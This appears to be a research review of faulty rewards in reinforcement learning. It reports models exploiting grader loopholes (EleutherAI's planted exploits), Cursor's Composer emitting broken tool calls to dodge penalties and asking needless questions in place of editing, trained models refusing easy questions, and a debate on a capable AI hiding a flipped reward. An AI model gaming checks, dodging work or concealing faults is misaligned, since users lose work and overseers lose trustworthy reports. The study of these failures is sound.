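*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a real reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a real reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the preceding state has a potential of 0, the added reward makes the first worth $1{,}000\gamma$ and the second $100 + 10\gamma$. The first therefore scores higher whenever $\gamma$ is above $10/99$, or about 0.1, and almost all practical settings are well above that.

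Grześ shows that the right way to prevent this is to set the potential of the last state to zero and still give $F$ on the last step. That step then cancels whatever potential the policy has gained since the start, leaving only the fixed term $\Phi(s_0)$. Withholding the progress reward on the last step would only move the problem back one step, because the sum would then end with the potential of the second-to-last state. The last state's potential must also be zero when a time limit ends the episode, since any state can then be the last.

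*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out a drawback of this repair. In a task whose only reward comes at the goal, it gives every finite episode that misses the goal the same return, however close the episode came. The paper proposes relaxing the guarantee to speed up learning, then recovering the best policy at a later stage.

The formula also shows when a per-step penalty is harmless. A constant potential $\Phi$ adds $(\gamma - 1)\Phi$ to the reward at each step, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\Phi = 100$, the policy loses 1 point per step. If the final potential is set to zero, the policy instead loses 100 points on the last step, which equals the discounted total of losing 1 point per step forever. Ending the episode therefore doesn't avoid any of the penalty. The learned end state in imitation learning serves the same purpose by allowing time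 after the episode to have a nonzero value.

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, even when that policy is degenerate. In the room with the stairwell, progress bonuses added this way would shift the returns of −15 and −12 by the same amount, so falling would still score higher.

### Rewards that rank every output correctly can still be hackable

A fault in the reward that could mislead training does not always do so. Nearly every imperfect reward is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, mainly because the reward has to rank some policies that act randomly.

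Suppose the true reward is 1 for a full solution, 0.5 for a partial solution and 0 for a blank, while the grader gives 1, 0.8 and 0. The grader ranks these outputs correctly, but it can still rank policies incorrectly. A policy that writes a full solution 70% of the time and otherwise leaves a blank earns an average true reward of 0.7, while one that always writes partial solutions earns 0.5. The grader gives the first policy an average of 0.7 and the second 0.8, so the worse policy scores higher. To avoid every such reversal, the grader would have to match the relative gaps between outputs as well as their order.

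The general proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a sum of rewards, each weighted by the discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. The theorem requires a finite number of states and actions, rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and a set of policies that allows some continuous variation. Under these conditions, if two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, then either they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Restricting the set to policies that are close to the best under the flawed reward, or to nearly deterministic ones, does not avoid this result, because both sets still allow continuous variation.

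It is easier to find a useful reward that never contradicts the true one when the set of policies is finite. Rewarding a cleaning robot for two of three equally valuable rooms, but not the third, never reverses the true order of two cleaning plans. Rewarding it for the attic alone does, because cleaning the attic then scores higher than cleaning both other rooms. Skalse and colleagues state that every finite set with at least two different policies allows some useful reward that simplifies or refines the true one without contradicting it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition to require that the policies' action counts not all lie on one straight line. The counts of two policies always lie on a line, and any reward that distinguishes the two must put them in either the true order or the opposite one.

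The theorem applies to much of practical training, since a language model can adjust its probabilities continuously. But Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts cases in which an excellent but complicated policy scores badly. Such cases rarely matter, because training would be unlikely to find that policy anyway. They suggest that later work should weight each reversal by how likely training is to encounter it.

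### A tiny reward can decide between tied outputs

In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) studies how a small change in the reward affects the best policy. If no reward changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the highest achievable return changes by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, but the best policy may change completely. Xu proves that the best policy changes continuously when there is a single best action in every situation, for the original reward and all rewards close to it. When several actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make any one of them the only best action.

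A test script that gives a crashing program the same 1 point as a correct one creates a tie. If the designer then subtracts 0.001 per token, a correct program of 500 tokens scores 0.5 and a crashing line of 5 tokens scores 0.995. A penalty a million times smaller would still make the crashing line the single best output. Xu also notes that a small bonus for a well-formatted answer can break a tie the way the designer wants.

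If the maximum return hardly changes, a switch in the best behaviour may be hard to detect from a log of rewards. When each answer receives a single reward, though, small reward errors can change which output is best only if the top outputs are tied or nearly tied. If the best output leads every other by 0.2 points, errors smaller than 0.1 cannot change which one is best.

Xu's results assume an infinite-horizon task with discounting, continuous rewards, and compact sets of states and actions (any finite set is compact). A language model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum length automatically meets the last two conditions. The assumption that training finds an exactly optimal policy is more restrictive. Xu proves that adding a reward for randomness, known as entropy regularisation, removes the sudden jumps but sacrifices some reward.

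A KL penalty has a similar effect. Under the best policy for such a penalty, a reward gap of $\Delta$ between two outputs multiplies their odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.001 changes the odds by only 1%. A gap of 0.5, roughly the gap between the crash and the 500-token program, multiplies them by about 148. So the KL penalty smooths out tiny reward differences but provides little protection once the length penalty is large.

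### Which faults training learns

Whether a policy moves towards a wrongly rewarded output also depends on how it learns. Shang and colleagues classify reward errors as harmful, harmless or beneficial according to their effect on policy-gradient training. They prove their results for a simplified learner that responds to a single prompt, chooses from a finite list of complete outputs and follows the exact gradient in very small steps. This learner has one adjustable weight for each feature of the outputs, whereas a real language model is a neural network trained with gradients estimated from samples.

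A reward error usually does no harm if the output it affects still scores below the policy's average. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and the policy's attempts average −0.6. A blank should also score −1, but a bug gives it −0.7. Blanks are still below average, so they become less frequent. If the bug gives them −0.5 instead, they are above average and become more frequent at first, although a correct answer still scores far more. A below-average output can also become more frequent if it shares many features with better-scoring ones, because updates that reinforce those can raise its probability too.

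The policy's average reward never falls in this idealised setting, so an output that starts below the average stays below it. In real training, a bad update can lower the average, and a previously harmless error may then become harmful.

A wrongly rewarded output can harm training even when another output scores higher. If it scores above average and the policy produces it much more often than the best output, training first concentrates the policy on it. The policy then produces so few other outputs that learning nearly stops.

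The resulting delay can be arbitrarily long, but the proof guarantees only a slow increase relative to the normal learning time. If the best output starts with probability $p$, training takes at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$ when the mediocre output is present and at most on the order of $p^{-1}$ when it is absent. The guaranteed ratio between the two times therefore rises by only about 19% for each tenfold drop in $p$. This result assumes that the outputs share no features. When the features of the best and mediocre outputs point in opposite directions, the policy may never reach the best one, and when they are similar, the mediocre output does not necessarily delay training.

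The same result implies that some reward errors can help training. In one simulation, the best output earned 1 point, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. A policy trained on these correct rewards first settled on the mediocre output and stayed there for a long time. When Shang and colleagues deliberately changed the mediocre output's reward to −1, the policy went straight to the best output and so improved faster as measured by the correct rewards.

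An experiment tested this idea on Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each prompt gave two formatting instructions, such as starting the response with a verb, and the goal was to follow both. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only if the model followed both. When the untrained model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the model initially followed each instruction about equally often, both rewards tended to work.

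In some further runs with unequal starting probabilities, however, the model learned both instructions quickly with partial credit, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed. Removing partial credit to keep the model from settling on a mediocre policy therefore risks leaving it with too few rewarded answers to learn from.

In another experiment, Shang and colleagues tested whether the theory helps choose a reward model. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and measured the improvement with a separate reward model, treated as the ground truth. People usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks a better answer above a worse one. The researchers changed this measure so that a wrong ranking did not count when all the worse answers still scored below the policy's average. The new measure usually predicted training results better, but its correlation with them stayed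 below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to answers the model rarely produces, as the theory also suggests, did not consistently help.

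## Controlled experiments with faulty rewards

Researchers test whether a reward causes a behaviour by training otherwise identical policies on different rewards and comparing the results. They have done this with simulated robots, traffic control, question answering and programming tasks.

### Imitation learning, 2018–2021

In 2018, Kostrikov and colleagues tested how much a policy can learn just from the imitation reward $-\log(1-D)$ always being positive. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls, and fixed the discriminator's output $D$ at 0.5, so that every step earned 0.69 and the policy learned nothing about the expert. The policy still scored around 1,000 points per episode, about a third of the expert's score, and outscored a policy trained to copy the expert's recorded actions directly. A moderately good score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence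 that a policy has learned from the demonstrations.

The same reward failed completely on tasks where a simulated robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, even with 600 human demonstrations. When Kostrikov and colleagues let the algorithm learn a reward for the state after the episode, it soon imitated the human operators.

That remedy has a weakness when an episode can end in several ways. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) compares rewards in five small grid worlds. In two, an episode ends only when the policy reaches the goal, while in the other three it also ends if the policy fails, for instance by opening the wrong door or stepping into lava. The table gives success rates over three training runs with 20 test episodes each.

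| Reward | Empty room | Locked door | Open the red door | Red door, then blue | Avoid lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive, $-\log(1-D)$ | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative, $\log D$ | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant negative, $\log 0.5$ | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned end state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Either sign, $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

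With the always-positive reward, policies stayed in the grid until the time limit. With the constant penalty, policies learned to solve the empty room without demonstrations, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop losing points. But when the task was to open a red door and then a blue one, opening the blue door ended the episode immediately, and policies trained with the same penalty never succeeded.

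With the learned end state, the policy succeeded only 26% of the time in the room with four coloured doors, where opening any door ended the episode. Choosing doors at random would do about as well. Jena and colleagues suspect that the discriminator could not distinguish correct endings from wrong ones because both led to the same artificial state. However, they used their own version of the method with a different training algorithm, which may explain part of the gap.

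The reward that can take either sign did best in these grids, but it failed on several walking robots. In *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, Wang (2021) compared eight rewards on six simulated control tasks, running each combination five times. On a scale where 1 is roughly the expert's score, the always-positive reward scored at least 0.91 on every task. The either-sign reward scored about 0 on three tasks and 0.32 on a fourth. The always-negative reward scored about 0 on the same four tasks, but 0.89 on Reacher and 1.10 on HalfCheetah.

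Those two tasks run for a fixed number of steps in their standard versions, while the other four can end early, usually because the robot has fallen. The results match the theory of termination bias, because a negative reward did harm only where the policy could escape it by ending the episode. Wang concludes that survival bias may be less common than people had thought, but the test included few tasks in which it could do damage. A bonus for surviving usually helps a walking robot, since staying upright is a large part of walking.

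Even there, the bonus can be too large. When Wang used $e^D$ as the reward, each step earned between 1 point for the worst imitation and 2.72 for the best. The policy failed on one walking task and scored between 0.24 and 0.70 on the other three tasks that can end early. With $D$ itself as the reward, which has a minimum of zero, the policy scored at least 0.89 on all four. The training algorithm also mattered. On one of the walking tasks, the either-sign reward worked well with TD3 but poorly with PPO.

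### Missing and misweighted terms

A reward can also omit something the designer cares about, or give it too little weight. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine such rewards for four simulators: road traffic, the response to a COVID epidemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They paired each one with a "true" reward that they did not use in training. They then trained neural networks whose number of parameters varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator.

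Five of the nine faulty rewards led to lower true reward as the networks grew. In four of the five, true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, when the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour.

The clearest example involves cars merging onto a motorway. The true reward favoured short journeys, but the faulty one favoured a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge with only a slight disturbance to the traffic, while larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Suppose ten cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and all eleven would travel at 25 if another car merged. If that car stops instead, the average speed is $300/11 \approx 27.3$, so stopping scores higher even though one car never arrives.

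Four of the nine faulty rewards measured the right things with the wrong weights, and only one of these did harm as the networks grew. Of the four that measured something different from the true reward, three did harm. The ninth, which measured speed on only part of the road, also did harm. Nine rewards are too few to support a general rule, and a reward that is harmless at one training length can do harm at another. In Riverraid, an underweighted penalty for jerky movement caused no harm as the networks grew, but longer training with it first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

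Some of the harm depends on the choice of true reward. In the epidemic simulator, the larger networks imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the true reward also included a political penalty for restricting people before an outbreak was visible. In the insulin simulator, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and the true reward was based on the cost of treatment. Unlike a policy that parks a car, these policies do real work towards a defensible goal.

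Making policies more capable by means other than larger networks also lowered the true reward. Finer control over acceleration lowered it in the traffic task, and more accurate infection data lowered it slightly in the epidemic task. In most cases, the faulty and true rewards were still strongly positively correlated, even for fully trained policies, so checking the correlation would not have revealed the problem. The correlation was negative only for the motorway reward based on average speed. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller policy, but each detector they tried did little better than chance in at least one setting.

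### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

Some graders give a language model +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, including "I don't know". In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared this two-valued reward with a three-valued one that gives 0 for declining to answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark and supplied it with retrieved documents. They also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for declining. The break-even probabilities in the table follow from the formula given earlier.

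| Reward for declining | Break-even probability | Declined | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (two-valued) | 0 | 0.2% | 39.5% | 60.3% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 15.4% | 26.9% | 57.7% |
| 0 (three-valued) | 0.5 | 24.0% | 19.4% | 56.6% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 33.7% | 15.8% | 50.5% |

Moving from the two-valued to the three-valued reward lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and wrong answers by 20.1 points. If the two models otherwise had the same knowledge, the second would have answered only about 16% of the newly declined questions correctly, so declining was the right choice under its rule. Raising the reward for declining to +0.5 made the model decline another 9.7% of the questions and lowered accuracy by 6.1 points. By the same estimate, it would have answered about 63% of those questions correctly. Declining them still earns more reward on average under that rule, because the break-even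 probability is 75%, but most users would probably have wanted the answers.

The three-valued reward reduced accuracy more when no documents were retrieved. Without documents, Qwen2.5 7B, another open model, declined 66% of the CRAG questions and answered 24.9% correctly under this reward, compared with 35.3% correct under the two-valued reward. On MuSiQue, which has harder questions that need several reasoning steps, it declined 91% and answered 3.6% correctly, compared with 13.2% under the two-valued reward.

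*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each fixed penalty gives only one compromise between accuracy and the share of questions answered. Reinforced Hesitation therefore trains a separate model for each penalty. *TIAR* instead sets the reward for declining to answer separately for each question, from +1 when all the model's attempts fail to −1 when they all succeed. This keeps the break-even probability at 0.5 but penalises the model for declining easy questions.

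None of Wei and colleagues' models stopped answering altogether. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, designed a training set on which a model does stop. They mixed questions the model usually gets right with ones it usually gets wrong, so that answering everything would lose points on average. For example, if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 2 points, answering an easy question (95% right) averages 0.85 points and answering a hard one (5% right) averages −1.85. With equal numbers of each, answering everything averages −0.5 per question, while declining everything earns 0. The best policy declines only the hard questions and averages about 0.43.

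Che and colleagues made the model's first token a choice between answering and refusing, which let them calculate the exact probability of an answer. They tracked this probability on 500 easy questions that were not in the training data. Within ten training steps, the median probability that Qwen2.5-1.5B would answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In paired control runs, they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000, so penalties on hard questions had taught the model to refuse easy ones.

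Once the model almost always refuses, it is unlikely to recover. The gradient on a choice made with probability $p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is one half and about 0.00002 at the level these models eventually reached. The gradient from the KL penalty contains the same factor, so it nearly vanishes too. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, which looks like progress in the training log.

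A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly and stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps before the model began answering again. By the end, the median probability of answering was back to 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65. Che and colleagues avoided the collapse by requiring the model to answer every question and rewarding it for both correctness and accurate confidence estimates. On the same training set, accuracy rose, as did the share of questions on which the model was confident enough to answer. A system built this way can withhold low-confidence answers after training.

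GRPO often divides each score by the standard deviation of its group, which can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. If a group has one answer and seven refusals worth 0, the answer's adjusted score is $+\sqrt{7}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{7}$ if it is wrong, whether the penalty was 1 point or 9. The break-even probability is then 0.5, whatever the designer intended. Che and colleagues confirmed this by training a small decision layer on a frozen model with penalties of 1, 4 and 9.

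They suggest that TruthRL avoided collapse because answering everything did not lose points on its training data. This explanation fits the runs with retrieved documents better than the runs without them. Without documents, Qwen2.5 7B initially answered 31% of the CRAG test questions correctly and 48% wrongly, which would lose points on average, but it still answered about a third of the questions after training. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including the forced choice at the first token.

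### Testing the break-even formula

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested the break-even formula directly in *Honesty Is a Race* by training models on tasks where an unsupported claim always earns a reward. In one task, a language model sees a Python function with a bug. The answer "correct" earns a reward of $b$ without any check. The answer "buggy" earns $r$, but only if the model also gives an input on which the function fails. According to the formula, honesty earns more than bluffing on average when $pr/b$ is above 1, where $p$ is the model's chance of finding such an input.

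The experiments covered seven set-ups: two code models, four versions of a logic puzzle, and school mathematics problems with a reward for declining. A run counted as collapsed if the model gave honest verdicts in at most 20% of the cases where bluffing increases the reward. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, but in six of the seven set-ups, runs with a ratio far enough below 1 did.

When the ratio was just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model could improve in time. Bottman and Oblomkov showed this by replacing the checker in some runs with a lottery, which rewarded the honest verdict at random with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The checker and the lottery gave the same average reward at the start, but only the checker gave more as the model improved. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, every lottery run collapsed, while five of the checked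 runs stayed honest or recovered and two ended in between. On one logic puzzle with a ratio of 0.95, all four checked runs became less honest at first, then recovered to between 68% and 85% as the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87.

The same effect appeared in the mathematics runs, where the model could answer "I don't know". The model initially solved 70% of the problems it attempted. With a penalty of about 9 points for a wrong answer, it ended up declining almost every problem in both runs. With a penalty of about 3 points, it kept answering in the only run, although its initial accuracy was slightly below the level at which answering and declining would score equally on average.

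A ratio above 1 does not guarantee steady progress either. At 1.25, the code models' honest verdicts fell nearly to zero and were still recovering when training ended. The training set also contained correct programs, and learning to call those correct made the model more likely to call buggy ones correct too. In a run without correct programs, the model recognised 92% of buggy programs after ten steps, compared with 26% in the ordinary run, but by step 30 it called every correct program buggy.

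Raising the reward for honesty too far did similar harm. With a ratio of 2, the two code models recognised 79% and 78% of correct programs after 100 steps, about as many as before training. With a ratio of 3, they recognised only 45% and 52%. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a high ratio and lowering it once the model has improved. On the harder logic puzzle, models that first trained on a reward for valid proofs alone stayed at least 67% honest after the switch to the lower ratio. Models that trained at the lower ratio from the start fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered to no more than 47% by the end.

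### Planted loopholes in graders

Unlike a refusal, an exploit for a programming grader usually requires specific code that a model may rarely write by chance. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, studies this using about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed grader, and a single secure grader checks whether a submission really works. The easiest exploit is to include a particular string as a comment. In one of the hardest, the grader computes the expected outputs from the same inputs it gives the submitted program, so the program can replace those inputs with ones whose answers it knows. Each problem description contains a hint, presented as a specification, log or error message, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

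EleutherAI trained mainly the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3 and tried many training settings. Unless prompted to look for exploits, the models learned them very slowly or not at all. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure graders' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Part of that gap came from genuine attempts with bugs, which passed the flawed grader because it had too few tests.

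The group then fine-tuned models directly on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Models that are similarly good at finding exploits can therefore differ in how often they use them, which complicates Pan and colleagues' finding that more capable policies exploit faulty rewards more. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request. One exception was replacing functionality with a mock version, which Qwen and GPT-OSS managed only after fine-tuning. EleutherAI plans to use the problems to test ways of detecting and suppressing such behaviour.

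Training can also settle on a worthless output that earns a low reward. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, by Mukherjee, describes a single run that trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was minus the distance between the output's length and 20 characters, regardless of content. Any 20 characters would have earned the maximum, 0, but the model ended up writing random numbers up to its 256-token limit. Mukherjee calls this reward hacking, but 256 characters of filler would score −236, far below a short summary. Once every output had the same length, all of them earned the same reward, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from.

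Mukherjee did no comparison run, so it is unclear whether the reward, the training settings or chance led the model to the filler. The experiments that changed only the reward can show whether the reward caused a behavior. But their designers chose the faults, and often the training data too, so a count like Pan and colleagues' five harmful rewards out of nine does not estimate how often ordinary training runs go wrong.

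## Case reports: sign errors and penalties in language-model training

OpenAI in 2019 and Cursor in 2026 described training faults that their engineers had introduced by accident. Companies choose which mistakes to publish, so these reports can't be used to estimate how common such faults are. They show how the faults affected working systems and how long staff took to notice.

### OpenAI's flipped reward

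Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. Each passage was 32 to 64 tokens long, and the model added 24 more. Freelance workers saw four continuations at a time and picked the happiest, and a reward model learned from their choices. Their instructions were to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as "strongly negative" and never to choose it, even if its tone was positive.

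While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model then learned to write text with the most negative score, while the KL penalty kept its English natural. It soon produced only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They called the bug remarkable because the result "was not gibberish but maximally bad output", and suggested giving every labeller a way to stop the training.

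The labelling method helps explain why the output was explicit and not just gloomy. A sad continuation sometimes wins a four-way comparison because the other three are sadder, but an explicit one never wins if the workers follow their instructions. The reward model therefore fits the data best by giving explicit text an extremely low score. The researchers mention "very low ratings", which may refer to an earlier version of the project that asked for ratings from 1 to 10. Under either method, explicit text scored lowest, so flipping the sign gave it the highest reward.

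The text stayed fluent because the second flip cancelled the first for the KL term, assuming that "the reward" means the whole training reward. In the notation used earlier, the intended reward, the reward after the first flip and the reward after both are

$$r - \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\rho} \;\;\to\;\; -r + \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\rho} \;\;\to\;\; -r - \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

Only the score $r$ ends up reversed.

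Ziegler and colleagues did not publish the faulty lines, so any reconstruction of them is inference. At least two different mistakes would train the same policy:

```
# the whole reward negated, and the log ratio computed backwards
log_ratio = logp_reference - logp_policy
reward = -(score - beta * log_ratio)

# only the score negated
log_ratio = logp_policy - logp_reference
reward = -score - beta * log_ratio
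```

The researchers' wording fits the first version better, but the model's behaviour could not distinguish them.

The published settings also show how a model can change its subject matter completely and still stay close to the reference model. For the sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the KL divergence at 10. If a policy writes only one kind of text, and the reference model writes that kind with probability $q$, the divergence can be as low as $-\log q$. At a divergence of 10, a model can therefore write only explicit text if the reference model would do so in at least one continuation in 22,000. This is only an illustration, because the account does not give the setting for the faulty run.

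The same automatic adjustment would have made a single flip worse. It raises $\beta$ by up to 2% per step whenever the divergence is above its target, which normally pulls the model back. If the KL term rewards drift, raising $\beta$ increases that reward instead, and can double it every 35 steps. This is one reason to believe the researchers' remark that flipping the reward usually produces incoherent text.

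OpenAI's blog post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), by the same people, describes the incident in almost the same words, so there is effectively one source. Neither account includes samples from the faulty model or a record of its reward during training. The basic claim is still easy to believe, because the formula for the best policy predicts this result and the authors had little to gain by inventing an embarrassing mistake.

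### The debate about sign errors in more capable systems

Two years before the paper appeared, Yudkowsky (2017) warned in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* about sign errors in a hypothetical AI with very broad abilities. He uses "hyperexistential risk" for outcomes worse than the death of everyone. If engineers gave such a system an exact description of human values, $V$, a single sign error would make it maximise $-V$ and seek out the worst outcome that people can conceive of. He argues that most faulty goals would "merely" kill everyone, because they contain no information about what people fear more than death.

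He proposes keeping that information out of early systems. For example, people who label training examples could give death and everything worse than death the same label. A system trained with a flipped sign then couldn't single out the worst cases.

OpenAI's labelling instruction had the opposite effect on a small scale. It separated explicit text from merely unhappy text, which trained the reward model to give explicit text the lowest scores. If the workers had judged happiness alone, the flipped reward would probably have produced gloomy stories instead. But without the instruction, a correctly trained model would have been freer to write explicit text in a cheerful tone. Yudkowsky's remedy therefore has a drawback, because a system that cannot distinguish bad outcomes from terrible ones cannot take extra care to avoid the terrible ones.

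Yudkowsky also considers adding a decoy to the goal, by declaring some harmless event, such as the existence of a sheet of paper with a particular code written on it, to be the worst possible outcome. A system with a flipped sign would then fill the universe with these sheets. He rejects the idea because a system that can design its own successor would realise that the event is only likely to happen because the goal mentions it, and would delete the decoy. This objection does not apply to GPT-2, which could not rewrite its reward. But a decoy would probably still have failed, because GPT-2 would have had to write the decoy text by chance before training could reinforce it.

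The OpenAI bug made some readers take the danger more seriously. In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a LessWrong discussion, the original poster asks whether a mistake that had already happened once could still be considered wildly improbable. The most direct reply is that developers would see the bad behaviour and switch the system off, because no system learns fast enough to stop them. Another contributor points out that a flipped sign would be so harmful only if almost everything else worked, since minimising an inaccurate description of human values would not lead to the worst outcome. A third thinks a system with a sign error could take control only if the developers had "no checksums on the process", and doubts that anyone would hand the economy to a single network trained by reinforcement learning.

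Those who are worried reply that a future system may learn faster than expected, developers racing each other may have little time for checks, and a capable system might hide the fault.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether someone examines the outputs while the system is still harmless. The 2019 run gives each side some support. A single sample would have revealed the bug, but nobody acted on one until the run was over. The delay did no harm because GPT-2 could only write short passages. A system that learns everything from a flipped reward would probably be too incompetent to hide the fault. That argument is weaker for a language model, which learns a great deal from ordinary text before reinforcement learning begins.

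*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that some language models, but not others, became better at mathematics when trained on rewards that had little, no or even negative correlation with the correct answer. A negative correlation is not the same as a complete reversal, but the result still means that a rising test score is weak evidence that the reward has the right sign.

### Cursor's broken tool calls and clarifying questions

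Testing a model before release gives less protection if the model keeps learning afterwards. Composer, the coding model in Cursor's editor, learns partly from its users, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in a company post of 26 March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor deploys a version of Composer, collects billions of tokens of its exchanges with users and turns the users' reactions into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it for any decline in quality and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor uses real users because they are much harder to simulate than the computers they work on.

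Cursor's Composer model works through tool calls, which are structured requests such as reading a file or running a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so a failed task could earn a negative reward only if all its calls were valid. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and counting them as negative.

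Another fault discouraged Composer from editing users' code. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Cursor wants the model to ask about ambiguous requests, but Jackson and colleagues write that "due to a particular quirk in our reward function, the incentive never reverses". They add that without intervention, the share of responses with edits falls steeply. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward to stabilise that rate. The post does not describe the change.

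An avoidable penalty alone would not explain an edit rate that keeps falling. Suppose a good edit earns 1 point, a bad edit loses 1 and a question earns 0. By the break-even formula, the model should ask a question when its chance of a good edit is below 50% and edit otherwise, so the edit rate should level off.

A reward that scores each edit relative to the average edit would keep pushing the rate of edits down. Suppose four kinds of task are equally common, edits on them are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and asking a question always scores 0. The average edit is worth 2.5, so edits on the two lowest kinds score −1.5 and −0.5, and the model learns to ask questions there instead. The average of the remaining edits is now 3.5, so edits on the third kind score −0.5 and the model stops making those too. It ends up editing only on the best kind of task, although every edit was worth making. This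 would fit Cursor's description, though Cursor may have meant a different quirk.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in training on real use, because real users notice bad work. They write that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, but in both of their cases the reward failed to capture this. A user who received a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor discarded the example before it could affect training.

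The method seemed to help overall. In a comparison on live users, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. But Cursor published no rates for either fault, apart from a chart of the edit percentage over time. Nobody outside the company has checked its account, and doing so would require access to its training data.

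### How a discarded sample can gain probability

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the benefit of broken calls and made them "deliberately". Ordinary policy-gradient updates could produce the same behaviour without any planning. Cursor has not published the algorithm behind its real-time training, so the reasoning below is about a simple policy, not Composer itself.

Suppose the policy has two actions. It can attempt the task, with probability $a$, or emit a broken call, with probability $b = 1 - a$. Each action has an adjustable weight, and a larger weight makes the action more probable. If an attempt scores $A$ points above the baseline, a training step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by

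$$\Delta\theta_{\text{attempt}} = \eta A b, \qquad \Delta\theta_{\text{broken}} = -\eta A b$$

After a failure, $A$ is negative, so the weight of the attempt falls and the weight of the broken call rises by the same amount. The software discards broken calls, so they never contribute an update. They gain probability only because the two probabilities must add up to 1. If the policy starts with $a = 0.9$, one failure with $A = -1$ and $\eta = 1$ lowers the probability of an attempt from 90% to 88% and raises that of a broken call from 10% to 12%.

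When a model has more than two possible outputs, penalising one raises the probability of each alternative in proportion to its current value, so common alternatives gain most. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated the updates that reinforce correct answers from those that penalise wrong ones, and found that penalties alone worked surprisingly well on mathematics problems. When a model already gives many correct answers, some of the probability taken from wrong answers goes to correct ones, but little of it can on a task the model almost never solves.

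Whether broken calls become more likely during training also depends on the baseline. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, with attempts succeeding 90% of the time on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones. A success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1, so attempts average 0.8 on easy tasks and −0.8 on hard ones. At the start, the policy breaks one call in five on both kinds of task. The table shows what happens on the hard tasks.

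| Baseline | Its value | Average attempt minus baseline | Broken calls on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.8 | Increase |
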